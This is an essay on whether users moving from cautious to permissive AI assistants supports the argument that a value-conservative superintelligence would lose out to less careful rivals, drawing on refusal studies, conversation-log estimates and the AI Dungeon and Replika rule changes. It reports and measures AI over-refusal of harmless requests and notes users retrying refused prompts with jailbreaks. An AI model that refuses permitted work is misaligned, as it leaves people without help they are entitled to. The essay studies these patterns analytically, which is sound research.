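# User migration from cautious to permissive AI assistants as evidence on competitiveness

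## The competitiveness objection and why chatbot users are cited as evidence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, and some assistants refuse more than others. A user who is refused can complain, rephrase the request or switch to a different assistant. In debates about long-term AI safety, people sometimes cite this switching as evidence about whether a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at almost any intellectual task, could be careful about human values without losing out to rivals that were not.

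The careful system in that question is a value-conservative AI, which acts only within options that people clearly endorse and abstains or asks when it is unclear what their values favor. Suppose a superintelligence tasked with reducing depression discovers a gene therapy that works better than any existing drug, but the therapy also dulls grief, and children inherit the change. People would disagree about whether this ends pointless suffering or damages a part of loving someone. Nobody has had to settle the matter before, and many people would probably answer differently depending on how it was described. A value-conservative AI would use only the treatments that people already accept, or it would ask people to decide about the therapy and wait for their answer.

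If people would have approved of the therapy after thinking it over, abstaining leaves them with years of avoidable depression, and even a pause for consultation causes some of that harm. Meanwhile, a company with a less careful system could sell the therapy at once and spend the proceeds on more research and computing power.

### Where the idea of a conservative AI comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described a similar design in *Conservative concept boundary*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on Arbital. It opens with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Both "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit these answers, but the first also includes −1 and every enormous odd number. A conservative learner prefers the second, narrower rule. After seeing five burritos, a conservative AI would make a sixth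 that resembles them, while a less conservative one might make an extreme object that fits the simplest description of a burrito but is poisonous.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from concepts to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy and cook ingredients rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. If an unusual step looked better on other grounds, the AI could ask the user to check it. He denied that the aim was to cripple the system's abilities. The concern he raised was about safety, because a powerful enough search might find a dangerous loophole in whatever counts as conservative.

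Taylor et al. (2016), a group that included Yudkowsky, suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that the system considers unambiguously positive. They warned that an AI that has learned "screwdriver" too narrowly may report that it cannot make any, because it accepts only the exact screwdrivers it has seen. For ambiguous cases, they pointed to a type of learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its evidence and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise, it reports an ambiguity and a human supplies the answer. In the depression example, "people want less suffering" and "people want to remain able to grieve" may both fit everything that people have approved so far. They imply different answers about the gene therapy, so the learner would stop and ask. The known efficient versions of the method handle only sets of hypotheses far simpler than those needed to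 describe human values.

Whether something resembles past examples is a different question from whether people clearly endorse it. A new antibiotic may have no precedent as a molecule, yet few people would object to it, while assisted dying is familiar and people disagree about it deeply. A value-conservative AI could therefore use many inventions that a strictly precedent-bound one would pass over, so its caution would limit it less. It might need to abstain even less often if it could reliably work out what existing values imply for a new case. Stuart Armstrong's research on "concept extrapolation", which he discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), aims to extend concepts sensibly to changed conditions, as when someone decides whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

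### The objection at full strength

The competitiveness objection is the claim that less cautious systems would displace a value-conservative AI, because its caution makes it perform worse or lose users. In the strongest version of the objection, a value-conservative superintelligence would likely have to pass over many of its best options because they are unclear cases. People have settled views mostly about things they have lived with, but a superintelligence is worth having largely because it can find things that nobody has lived with.

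Asking people helps only while they can follow the question and answer it in time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no human understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can forbid it and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

A rival that does not wait collects the gains and reinvests them, so even a small difference in yearly growth can become large over time. If two systems start with equal resources, and one grows by 12 per cent a year while the other grows by 10, the faster one has about two and a half times as much after fifty years. On this argument, a cautious developer that accepts the loss does not even prevent the contested gene therapy, because the rival ends up with most of the resources and introduces it anyway.

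Researchers call the burden of making an AI system safe the "alignment tax". In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara include the extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance compared with building an unaligned system. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and if it took away all performance, alignment would be impossible in practice. They credit Christiano with distinguishing two responses: companies and governments can agree to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers accept it willingly. Christiano argues that safety methods must be competitive because the first response is difficult. Without coordination, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk, so a developer cannot safely adopt a less efficient method alone.

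*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would fill the economic roles for which people want advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness". Users who switch assistants can provide evidence only about performance competitiveness, because they respond to the product and cannot see how hard it was to train.

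Hubinger rejected the proposal to "do nothing" as firmly as he rejected unsafe ones, because it leaves the world where it would have been by default. But he did not think every restriction made a system uncompetitive. One of the designs he examined, "microscope AI", takes no actions. Researchers train a model to make predictions, study what it has learned and use that knowledge in their own decisions. He thought it would work badly for decisions so small and numerous that having a human make each one would cost too much. For a few large decisions, such as those of a chief executive, he thought it might compete well, and customers might even pay extra to have a human decide. How much caution reduces competitiveness therefore depends on the work people want done, and the objection is weaker wherever human judgment is already part of the product.

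Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, expressed the trade-off mathematically. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β, and then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

An example with invented numbers shows how pessimism can lower the average value of an agent's choices. Suppose the gene therapy is worth 0.9 on a model with probability 0.6, 0.7 on a model with probability 0.3, and 0.1 on a model with probability 0.1, while existing drugs are worth 0.5 on all three. An agent that maximises average value chooses the therapy, which averages 0.76. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent must retain all three models, so the therapy's worst case is 0.1 and the agent chooses the drugs, losing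 0.26 on average. With β at 0.85, it drops the least likely model and chooses the therapy. The example simplifies by treating unclear values as uncertainty about reward, because people might know every consequence of the therapy and still disagree.

Cohen and Hutter also let the agent hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. They proved that, under their assumptions, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reports a similar result for an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations, including when some mistakes cannot be undone. These results partly answer the objection by showing that a cautious system need not keep asking forever. But the standard for success is the mentor's performance, and a rival superintelligence may do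 far better than any human mentor.

### From a refused request to a superintelligence

Nobody can yet observe superintelligences competing, but the assistant market has systems that differ in caution and users who can choose between them. A refusal is an assistant's decision not to do what the user asked, on grounds of safety, policy or lack of knowledge. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Besides the commercial services, some users can choose an open-weight model. Its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and alter it, including by removing its tendency to refuse.

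The inference from this market to the objection has four links:

1. Users dislike caution in an assistant.
2. Their dislike leads them to move to more permissive systems.
3. Developers loosen their own systems in response.
4. The same process would govern superintelligent systems, and value-conservative ones would lose.

Leading developers write as if they accept some of this. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, that it gives broad latitude to businesses building products on those models because it trusts that the ones with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It treats the risk of too much caution as equal to the risk of harm, and calls commercial success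 central to the company's mission. These statements are good evidence of what developers expect, but they do not show that users leave cautious assistants.

Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. Users may resent refusals but stay because the assistant does everything else well, or they may take one request elsewhere and come back the same day, so what they do after a refusal needs to be measured. Developers may loosen their rules because better training lets models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not because users are leaving. The argument could also hold for chatbots but tell us little about superintelligence, if a few governments or firms, rather than millions of subscribers, decided which systems ran. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of holding, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about a 40% chance.

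A broken link would defeat the claim that today's market confirms the objection, but it would not refute the objection. The argument from reinvested gains could still hold even if all chatbot users preferred a cautious assistant.

### Four kinds of caution

The inference also relies on the word "cautious", which is ambiguous. It can describe an assistant that refuses certain content, declines to answer when unsure, or asks before acting, or one whose developer limits which customers and purposes it serves. A user may dislike one of these and welcome another.

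Content refusals are based on a judgment that a request is harmful. For example, the developer's rules clearly forbid helping someone build a biological weapon. The situation is different when an assistant declines to state a drug dose because it does not know the right one. Nobody objects to that request, and the assistant is only unsure of a fact.

Asking before acting resolves doubt about what the user wants. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, which a clarifying question would have prevented. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Limits on customers and purposes apply before any conversation begins. For example, Anthropic requires companies that build on Claude to accept its usage policies. A developer could impose strict terms of this kind even if its system acts very boldly for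 the customers it serves.

Asking before acting most resembles the conduct of a value-conservative superintelligence. In both cases the system can do the task and no rule forbids it, but the system stops because it cannot tell whether people would endorse the result. OpenAI's rules also include a limited form of abstention, in which the model should default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. Refusing plainly harmful content is a poor match because the values in question are clear. Over-refusal is somewhat closer, because some of it occurs when a system cannot classify a borderline request and refuses to be safe.

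Downloads of altered open-weight models and complaints about refusals thus bear on the objection less directly than the freedom people give to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Even the comparison with agents is only partial. The owner of a cluttered desktop knows which files matter and can tell an agent in seconds. But no single user could answer for everyone about the inheritance of grief, and a superintelligence that waited for humanity to decide might wait for decades.

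## What refusals cost an assistant, and whether refused users leave

The argument from the assistant market begins with the claims that users dislike caution and that they leave because of it. Researchers have tested the first claim with votes, questionnaires and logs of real conversations. The second is harder to study because it concerns churn, which means abandoning a service altogether, not just one conversation. Companies can see which accounts become inactive, but outsiders mostly cannot.

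### How people judge a refusal

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on some of them and tested it on the others, where it matched his labels 88% of the time. The classifier then sorted the remaining replies, distinguishing ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to the current price of gold.

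Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and technical refusals won 16%, while ordinary answers won 36%. Ordinary answers won less than half the time because visitors declared many ties. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of the replies, the penalty was still about 37 percentage points for ethical refusals and 21 for technical ones.

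Voters penalized caution much less when it came with an answer. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Most of the penalty for refusing therefore seems to come from the missing answer, not the warning.

Many of the refusals were also questionable. OpenAI's automated moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool can miss harmful requests, so 70% is not an exact rate of over-refusal. Still, a model with better judgment could avoid many of these lost votes without helping anyone do harm. Refusals were unpopular even when the tool flagged the prompt, winning 11% of comparisons, compared with 7% when it did not.

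These votes probably make refusals look more damaging to an assistant than they are in ordinary use, because an Arena visitor often sees another model give the answer that the first one refused to give. Someone with one assistant open sees only the refusal, and may not know whether another assistant would have helped. A vote also concerns a single request, and people can prefer a rival's reply to one question but keep their usual assistant for everything else. Pasch warns that Arena's visitors are self-selected and may not resemble the wider public.

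How an assistant refuses matters as well. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and collected 3,840 ratings. The researchers gave each participant neutral-sounding requests and told them why they were asking. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response:

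- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer to discuss something safer
- a partial answer with general information but no usable detail

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Flat refusals scored worst, including on willingness to use the assistant again. Partial answers lowered every positive measure less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two styles fell in between. Participants' reactions depended most on whether the response matched what they expected, and the motive they had been given made almost no difference overall.

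A cautious developer could therefore recover much of the lost goodwill by changing how its assistant declines. But the partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague, and the assistant never said it was holding anything back. A value-conservative AI could not rely on that style, because people cannot settle an unclear case if they do not know the system has abstained. The participants were also role-playing, which differs from real use. They did not need the jokes, they saw prepared responses they could not reply to, and they only stated whether they would come back.

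Both of these studies mainly concern requests that might be harmful, but an assistant can also decline because it does not know the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 replies to questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. The replies included equal numbers of true answers and false ones that the researchers had generated on purpose. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, with or without an explanation such as that the system had found conflicting information.

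Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated answers almost two points higher than refusals on average, but true answers only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. For accuracy, they rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, which implies about 3.1 for the false answers, so participants seem to have regarded these as doubtful rather than wrong, and to have preferred a doubtful answer to a refusal.

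Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals, but had no clear effect in the groups that saw four. Participants did not find a system's other answers more credible when it refused some questions. They had no reason to, because the refusing systems gave false answers exactly as often as true ones, just like the system that never refused. The result could be different in a longer trial with an assistant whose refusals removed its worst answers.

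### How Kireyev isolates the effect of a refusal

Ratings show that refusals annoy people, but not what people do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this in logs of real conversations. He calls users' tendency to disengage after a refusal "refusal aversion" and measures it by whether the user sends another message after the assistant's first reply.

Comparing conversations that began with a refusal to those that began with an answer often overstates the effect of refusals on whether users continue, because the people who draw refusals differ from other users. Suppose 60% of ordinary users send a second message, but only 40% of people who type something crude to test the model do so, whatever it replies. If the model refuses only the testers, refused conversations will continue 20 percentage points less often, even though the refusals changed nobody's behaviour. For Koala-13b, an early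 open model, the raw gap in continuation rates was 21 points, but only about 3 remained after Kireyev accounted for what users had asked.

To separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the request, he uses the fact that language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. One prompt in his data asked for a cartoon episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into behaving like a dog. It appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Because the prompt was identical, chance largely determined who was refused.

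Few prompts recur this neatly, and Kireyev therefore extends the comparison to prompts that are merely similar. His method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the assistant's first reply and labels it as a refusal or not. A second, independent classifier agreed on 89% of the replies that both could label.
2. Software converts the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and adds a score for how risky it is. Kireyev keeps only messages with at least a slight risk score, because refusals are concentrated there.
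3. He records whether the user sent another message.
4. Statistical models use the content and risk of each prompt to estimate how likely the assistant was to refuse it, and how likely the user was to continue if the assistant answered.

The quantity to estimate is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | refused], the average effect of a refusal on whether the user continues, among conversations in which the assistant refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same conversation, so the method has to predict the missing one.

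In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, the user stopped. The predictive model estimated a 29.3% chance that this user would have continued after an answer, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 29.3 points. Kireyev averages these differences over all refused conversations. He then corrects for prediction errors using conversations in which the assistant did answer, giving more weight to prompts that resemble the refused ones. This version of GPT-4 Turbo refused the opening prompt in 5,943 of 36,410 conversations, and the estimated loss was 13.4 points.

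The estimate assumes that prompt content and risk capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step, which may not be true. For example, a model may react to a phrase typical of attempts to trick it, even though the 1,024 numbers don't reflect that phrase. If people who use such phrases also behave differently after a reply, the estimate will be wrong. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor like this would have to be to overturn his results. For six of his 13 precise estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts, while a weaker factor could overturn the rest.

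### What the estimates show

Kireyev started with 15 models and 354,127 conversations. Some models appear in more than one sample, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. He built the "risky" samples in the table only from conversations whose first message carried some risk. A negative number means refusals made users less likely to send another message.

| Model and sample | Date of conversations | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
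|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version), risky | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version), risky | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version), risky | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
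| GPT-4o-mini, risky | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | Apr–Aug 2023 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o, risky | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat or safety training | Apr–Aug 2023 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

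Seven of the 13 estimates show a loss, ranging from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a few of their intervals include a sizeable loss. The size of the effect also depends on who is asking. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o led to a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample, so the table is not a reliable ranking of models.

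Some users in the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample persisted after a refusal. Among those who wrote something in their next message, 78% repeated or escalated the request. About 17% tried a jailbreak, which is a trick for getting around a model's rules, compared with fewer than 5% after an answer. Of all messages after a refusal, 41% were blank. A blank message makes the model generate a new reply, and in the conversations Kireyev spot-checked, the model frequently produced what it had just refused. Much of this came from the same people repeatedly submitting near-identical prompts. When he compared only prompts from different users, the apparent gain shrank from 8.2 points to 1.9, and the interval again included zero.

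Users' persistence complicates the other estimates too. Across all 13 samples, 58% of the non-blank messages after a refusal retried the request and a further 20% escalated it. Sending another message is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction, and Kireyev treats his negative estimates as a minimum for the loss of satisfied use. The competitiveness objection, though, depends on whether users switch to a rival, and an annoyed user who is still arguing with the assistant has not yet done so.

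All the models in the table are old by late 2026. Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so Kireyev relied on two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. His LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and his WildChat conversations end in July 2025. Users of these free research sites were often enthusiasts or testers, and Kireyev warns against applying his numbers to consumer products.

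The loss from a refusal may have fallen over time. The estimate for the three GPT-4 versions declined from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then to 9.8, although the intervals overlap so much that the decline could be chance. The loss did not simply follow the refusal rate, which on the riskiest tenth of prompts rose from 11% to 42% between the first two versions and then fell to 26%. The newest model, GPT-4.1-mini, shows practically no loss across almost 3,000 refusals. But that sample came from only about 1,000 users, and people who appear in it more than once account for 96% of its conversations, so the result may reflect regular users who have learned to tolerate refusals.

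The effect of refusals is hardest to measure in the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 68% of risky opening prompts, often so predictably that few comparable answered conversations remained. An early version of Claude had an estimated loss of 25 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 53 to a gain of 3. Kireyev left both models out of his main results. The method requires a model that refuses some requests and answers similar ones, so outsiders will find it harder to use as developers make refusals more consistent.

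Even a large loss per refusal can be small for the service as a whole, because most conversations don't include one. Suppose that 2% of conversations do, and that each refusal lowers the chance of the user sending another message by 7.6 percentage points, the effect estimated for GPT-4o in general traffic. Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 would include a refusal, and about 15 users who would have sent another message would not. That is a loss of about 0.15 percentage points across all conversations.

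Kireyev's sample allows a rough check of the assumption. GPT-4o refused a risky opening message in 540 of 14,848 general conversations, or 3.6%, which would make the total loss about 0.28 points. With the highest estimate in the table, 17.4 points, and a refusal rate of 2%, the loss would be about 0.35 points. All of these figures measure lost next messages, and some of the people who stopped will have come back the next day.

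### From an abandoned conversation to a lost user

Churn could be much smaller than these figures suggest if people return, or much larger if repeated refusals eventually drive them away. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer preceded 90%. These percentages cover only customers who left, so they don't show what share of customers left after a failed exchange, which could be 2% or 50%. People who leave early have also had little time to experience more than three failures. And while a bank's chatbot that cannot process a payment has failed at its only job, a general assistant that declines one request may still be useful for hundreds of others.

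The average refusal rate also doesn't show how often any one person is refused. A crime novelist or a security researcher may be refused every day, while an accountant may go a year without a refusal. If refusals cause churn, it is probably concentrated among people like the novelist and the researcher, and an average over all users would barely show it. The churn would be hard for a developer to miss if refusals were spread randomly across conversations. If 2% of conversations included a refusal, someone with 100 conversations a month would then have about an 87% chance of meeting at least one, and an assistant that lost a tenth of the people it refused would lose almost 9% of such users every month.

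Nahar and colleagues provide some evidence that people can be annoyed by a reply without thinking less of the whole system. At the end of their experiment, participants rated the system on 13 items, including whether they were likely to use it in future. Average ratings did not differ between people who had seen no refusals, two or four. The exception was people with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. The session lasted about 17 minutes, nothing important depended on the answers, and there was no rival system to try, so it would be a stretch to conclude that months of refusals do no harm. Still, the result shows that disliking a reply is not enough evidence that someone dislikes the assistant.

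Awan and colleagues surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025 and found that 82% were multi-homing, which means using several competing services at the same time. When one assistant refuses a request, these users can take it to another service they already use and return to the first for everything else.

Users who multi-home, meaning they use several assistants, can easily take a refused request elsewhere without leaving the first assistant. How much this costs the developer depends on how it charges. If the user pays a fixed monthly fee, the developer loses no immediate revenue and saves some computing. A developer that charges by usage or earns money from advertising loses income immediately. The first assistant's developer could also lose revenue later if the user gets used to another assistant and eventually cancels. That process would be slow, and neither a one-time survey nor a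 log of single conversations could detect it.

About 15% of the frustrations named in the same survey were about censorship. That is enough to matter to a developer, but people can name a frustration without acting on it. Someone who complains about both refusals and false answers may also be hard to satisfy, since a model that refuses less by guessing more makes more mistakes.

Grok, the assistant made by xAI, has a reputation for being permissive, and its users in the survey ranked content policy first among their reasons for choosing it. A permissive reputation therefore seems to attract some people. Yet Grok's users gave it an average rating of only 3.50, compared with 3.80 for Claude. The two groups may have different standards, since a person who chose Grok to escape restrictions may resent the ones that remain, while a person who chose Claude for its writing may hardly notice its policy.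 The comparison therefore cannot show that Claude's rules are better, but it is some evidence against the idea that the more permissive assistant automatically has more contented users.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to model how people decide whether to make a risky request and which reply they prefer. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones, but they gave better answers and held larger shares of the modelled market. Their strictness allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models could become even more dominant if every developer had to follow the same moderation rules.

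Refusals might plausibly shift some demand to more permissive rivals, while stricter models keep the rest because they handle it better. In the strong version of the competitiveness objection, caution instead drives a system out of the market altogether. But the result depends on the quality gap. If a permissive model were just as capable, there might be nothing to offset its advantage on risky requests. These "market shares" also come from a model of people's votes on a free website, so they leave out prices, habits and the effort of switching services.

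Andrey Fradkin studied how demand moves between models in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. He found that new models gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly took demand from competing models, while others mainly brought in new demand, and many applications used several models at once. Growth in a permissive model's use therefore does not by itself show that cautious models lost users. The new users might be new to the market, or they might have added the permissive model to the ones they already used. The developers in his data also choose models for price, speed and ability as well as content policy.

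The market can remain concentrated even if people try several assistants. A June 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants found that the market was concentrated (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). A person may have four assistants on their phone and use one for nearly everything. When such a person takes a refused request to a second assistant, the first company mainly needs to know whether their ordinary requests will follow.

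A company could test whether refusals drive users away by randomly giving some accounts a stricter assistant and others a looser one, then comparing cancellations and use over several months. Kireyev explains that this is difficult for dangerous requests because the company would have to answer prompts that it should refuse under its own rules. Smaller businesses that build on another company's model usually cannot adjust its refusals. Testing over-refusals largely avoids the ethical problem. For example, a developer could test a version that no longer refuses questions about how to "kill" a computer process and see whether fewer people leave. Without such results, outsiders have to rely on what happened when services changed their rules for everyone, often at the same time as other changes.

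### What complaints can show

People who cite user migration as evidence often point to complaints. In 2026, as in earlier years, users have posted screenshots of refusals they consider absurd and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A screenshot can show that an assistant refused a particular harmless request. If many unconnected people report the same new refusal on the same day, the developer probably changed something. Complaints also show what people were trying to do, which can't be learned from a refusal rate.

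Kireyev's data suggest that complaints are more common after refusals. Users who continued after a refusal complained about the reply, without retrying the request, at eight times the rate of those who continued after an answer. But about 78% of the non-blank messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request, so complaints, changes of subject and everything else made up at most 22%. Public complaints are probably rarer still, because posting one takes more effort than typing a complaint into a chat.

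The main problem with public complaints is that nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. If a service has 10 million daily users and one in 10,000 posts a complaint each day, there will be 1,000 new complaints daily, while 99.99% of users post none. If the service doubles in size, complaints will double too, even if users are just as satisfied as before. To a journalist or developer reading the forum, this would look like growing dissatisfaction.

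A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret, because some users leave after a refusal without saying anything. Others complain because they want to stay, such as those who write long posts asking a company to relax its rules. Threats to cancel are easy to make and easy to forget. A receipt for a cancelled subscription is better evidence, but people can cancel a paid plan and keep using the free version, or come back the following month.

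Even a user who has left may not know what caused the refusal. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes research on the written policies of 14 generative AI tools and their users' experiences. Unlike a message board, which checks only what people post, these tools must check both the user's instructions and their own replies. A complaint that "the model refuses everything" may therefore concern a separate filter on the request or the reply, which the developer could fix without making the model itself more permissive.

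Complaints are more informative when a researcher can follow the people who made them, but the researcher also needs a comparison group. Suppose 100 of 500 users who complained about refusals in March had stopped using the service by June. If 90 of 500 similar users who never complained had also stopped, the refusals would account for at most about 10 of the 100 departures, and fewer if the people who complained were already less attached to the service.

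## What users did when services became stricter or looser

If many users leave soon after a service suddenly makes its rules stricter or looser, and nothing else happened at the time, the rule change probably caused them to leave. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it lets researchers compare the same people before and after the change, even though nobody assigned them to groups.

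When a service changed its rules, something else nearly always happened at the same time. After a sudden tightening, users may also dislike both the strict rules and the loss of something they already had. Someone who joins a service that was strict from the start has lost nothing, so the cases of tightening below probably overstate how many users a consistently cautious assistant would lose.

### AI Dungeon's content filter, 2021

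AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. Its developer, Latitude, built it on OpenAI's GPT-3. Latitude said the game had 1.5 million monthly active users before the filter, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Latitude raises $3.3 million for its AI platform*.

OpenAI discovered that some players of AI Dungeon were producing sexual stories about children and told Latitude, the game's maker, to act. On 26 April 2021, Latitude started testing a filter without telling players. Utah Business reported that the filter blocked far more than it should have, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Latitude also planned to have people review flagged stories, even private ones. A Wired report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes players who wrote explicit fiction about adults and didn't want strangers reading it. Within three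 weeks, the game's Google Play rating had fallen from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

Some players turned to NovelAI, a new storytelling service that promised privacy and fewer restrictions. More than 6,000 people joined its chat server within days, before it had a product. About three months later, it had 40,000 registered users and over 10,000 active subscribers, according to a promotional case study by CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power.

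Even if all 40,000 had left AI Dungeon for good, they would have been less than 3% of its monthly players. Losing the 10,000 subscribers could have mattered more, because only a small part of a free game's audience usually pays. If AI Dungeon had 50,000 subscribers, for example, NovelAI might have taken up to a fifth of them.

AI Dungeon was still attracting new players in early 2022, when Angie Lee reported in *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines* that the game had over 1.5 million users and averaged 150,000 new players a month. These figures make a collapse in its audience unlikely. They don't prove that the audience held steady, because "users" may not mean monthly active users, and new players could have been replacing others who left.

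NovelAI's early subscribers probably accepted a weaker model because they wanted other things the service offered. Its storytelling model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest version of GPT-3. This is some of the best evidence for the competitiveness objection, because it suggests that some users will give up quality to escape restrictions. However, NovelAI also encrypted stories and let writers edit the text more freely, and some subscribers may have cared more about these features than about the content rules.

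Players had other reasons to worry about privacy. Someone used a security hole to access AI Dungeon's systems between 15 and 19 April, a week before the filter appeared, according to AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*. On 27 May, the company learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories were on the message board 4chan. It traced them to a contractor labelling data for one of OpenAI's suppliers. A player who left that spring might have been angry about the filter, afraid of exposure, or both.

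Latitude partly reversed the change in August. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, requests that triggered OpenAI's filter then went to Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Those models were slower, but players could continue their stories. The reversal may have prevented further losses, so the figures from early 2022 can't show what would have happened under the original filter.

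### Replika's removal of erotic role-play, 2023

Replika is a companion app whose users talk to the same character for months or years, often as a friend or romantic partner. The company said it had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). In early February 2023, it removed erotic role-play, which had been part of the paid version. Characters that used to flirt began changing the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old behavior.

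*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Harvard Business School, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. The number of posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. People also posted four times as much overall, so the share of posts that were negative rose less, from about 25% to 38%.

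The researchers found no similar rise in negativity during the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the anger. But the posts measure mood and don't show how many people left. Even 321 posts about refunds amount to only about one for every 780 paying users.

The best usage figures are estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Shah (2023), in *MMM*, reported that between the period of the update and the week beginning 20 March, weekly users fell by 26%, downloads by 42% and revenue from in-app purchases by 33%. That is a serious loss for any app in about five weeks, and it is the clearest case here of a stricter rule driving people away.

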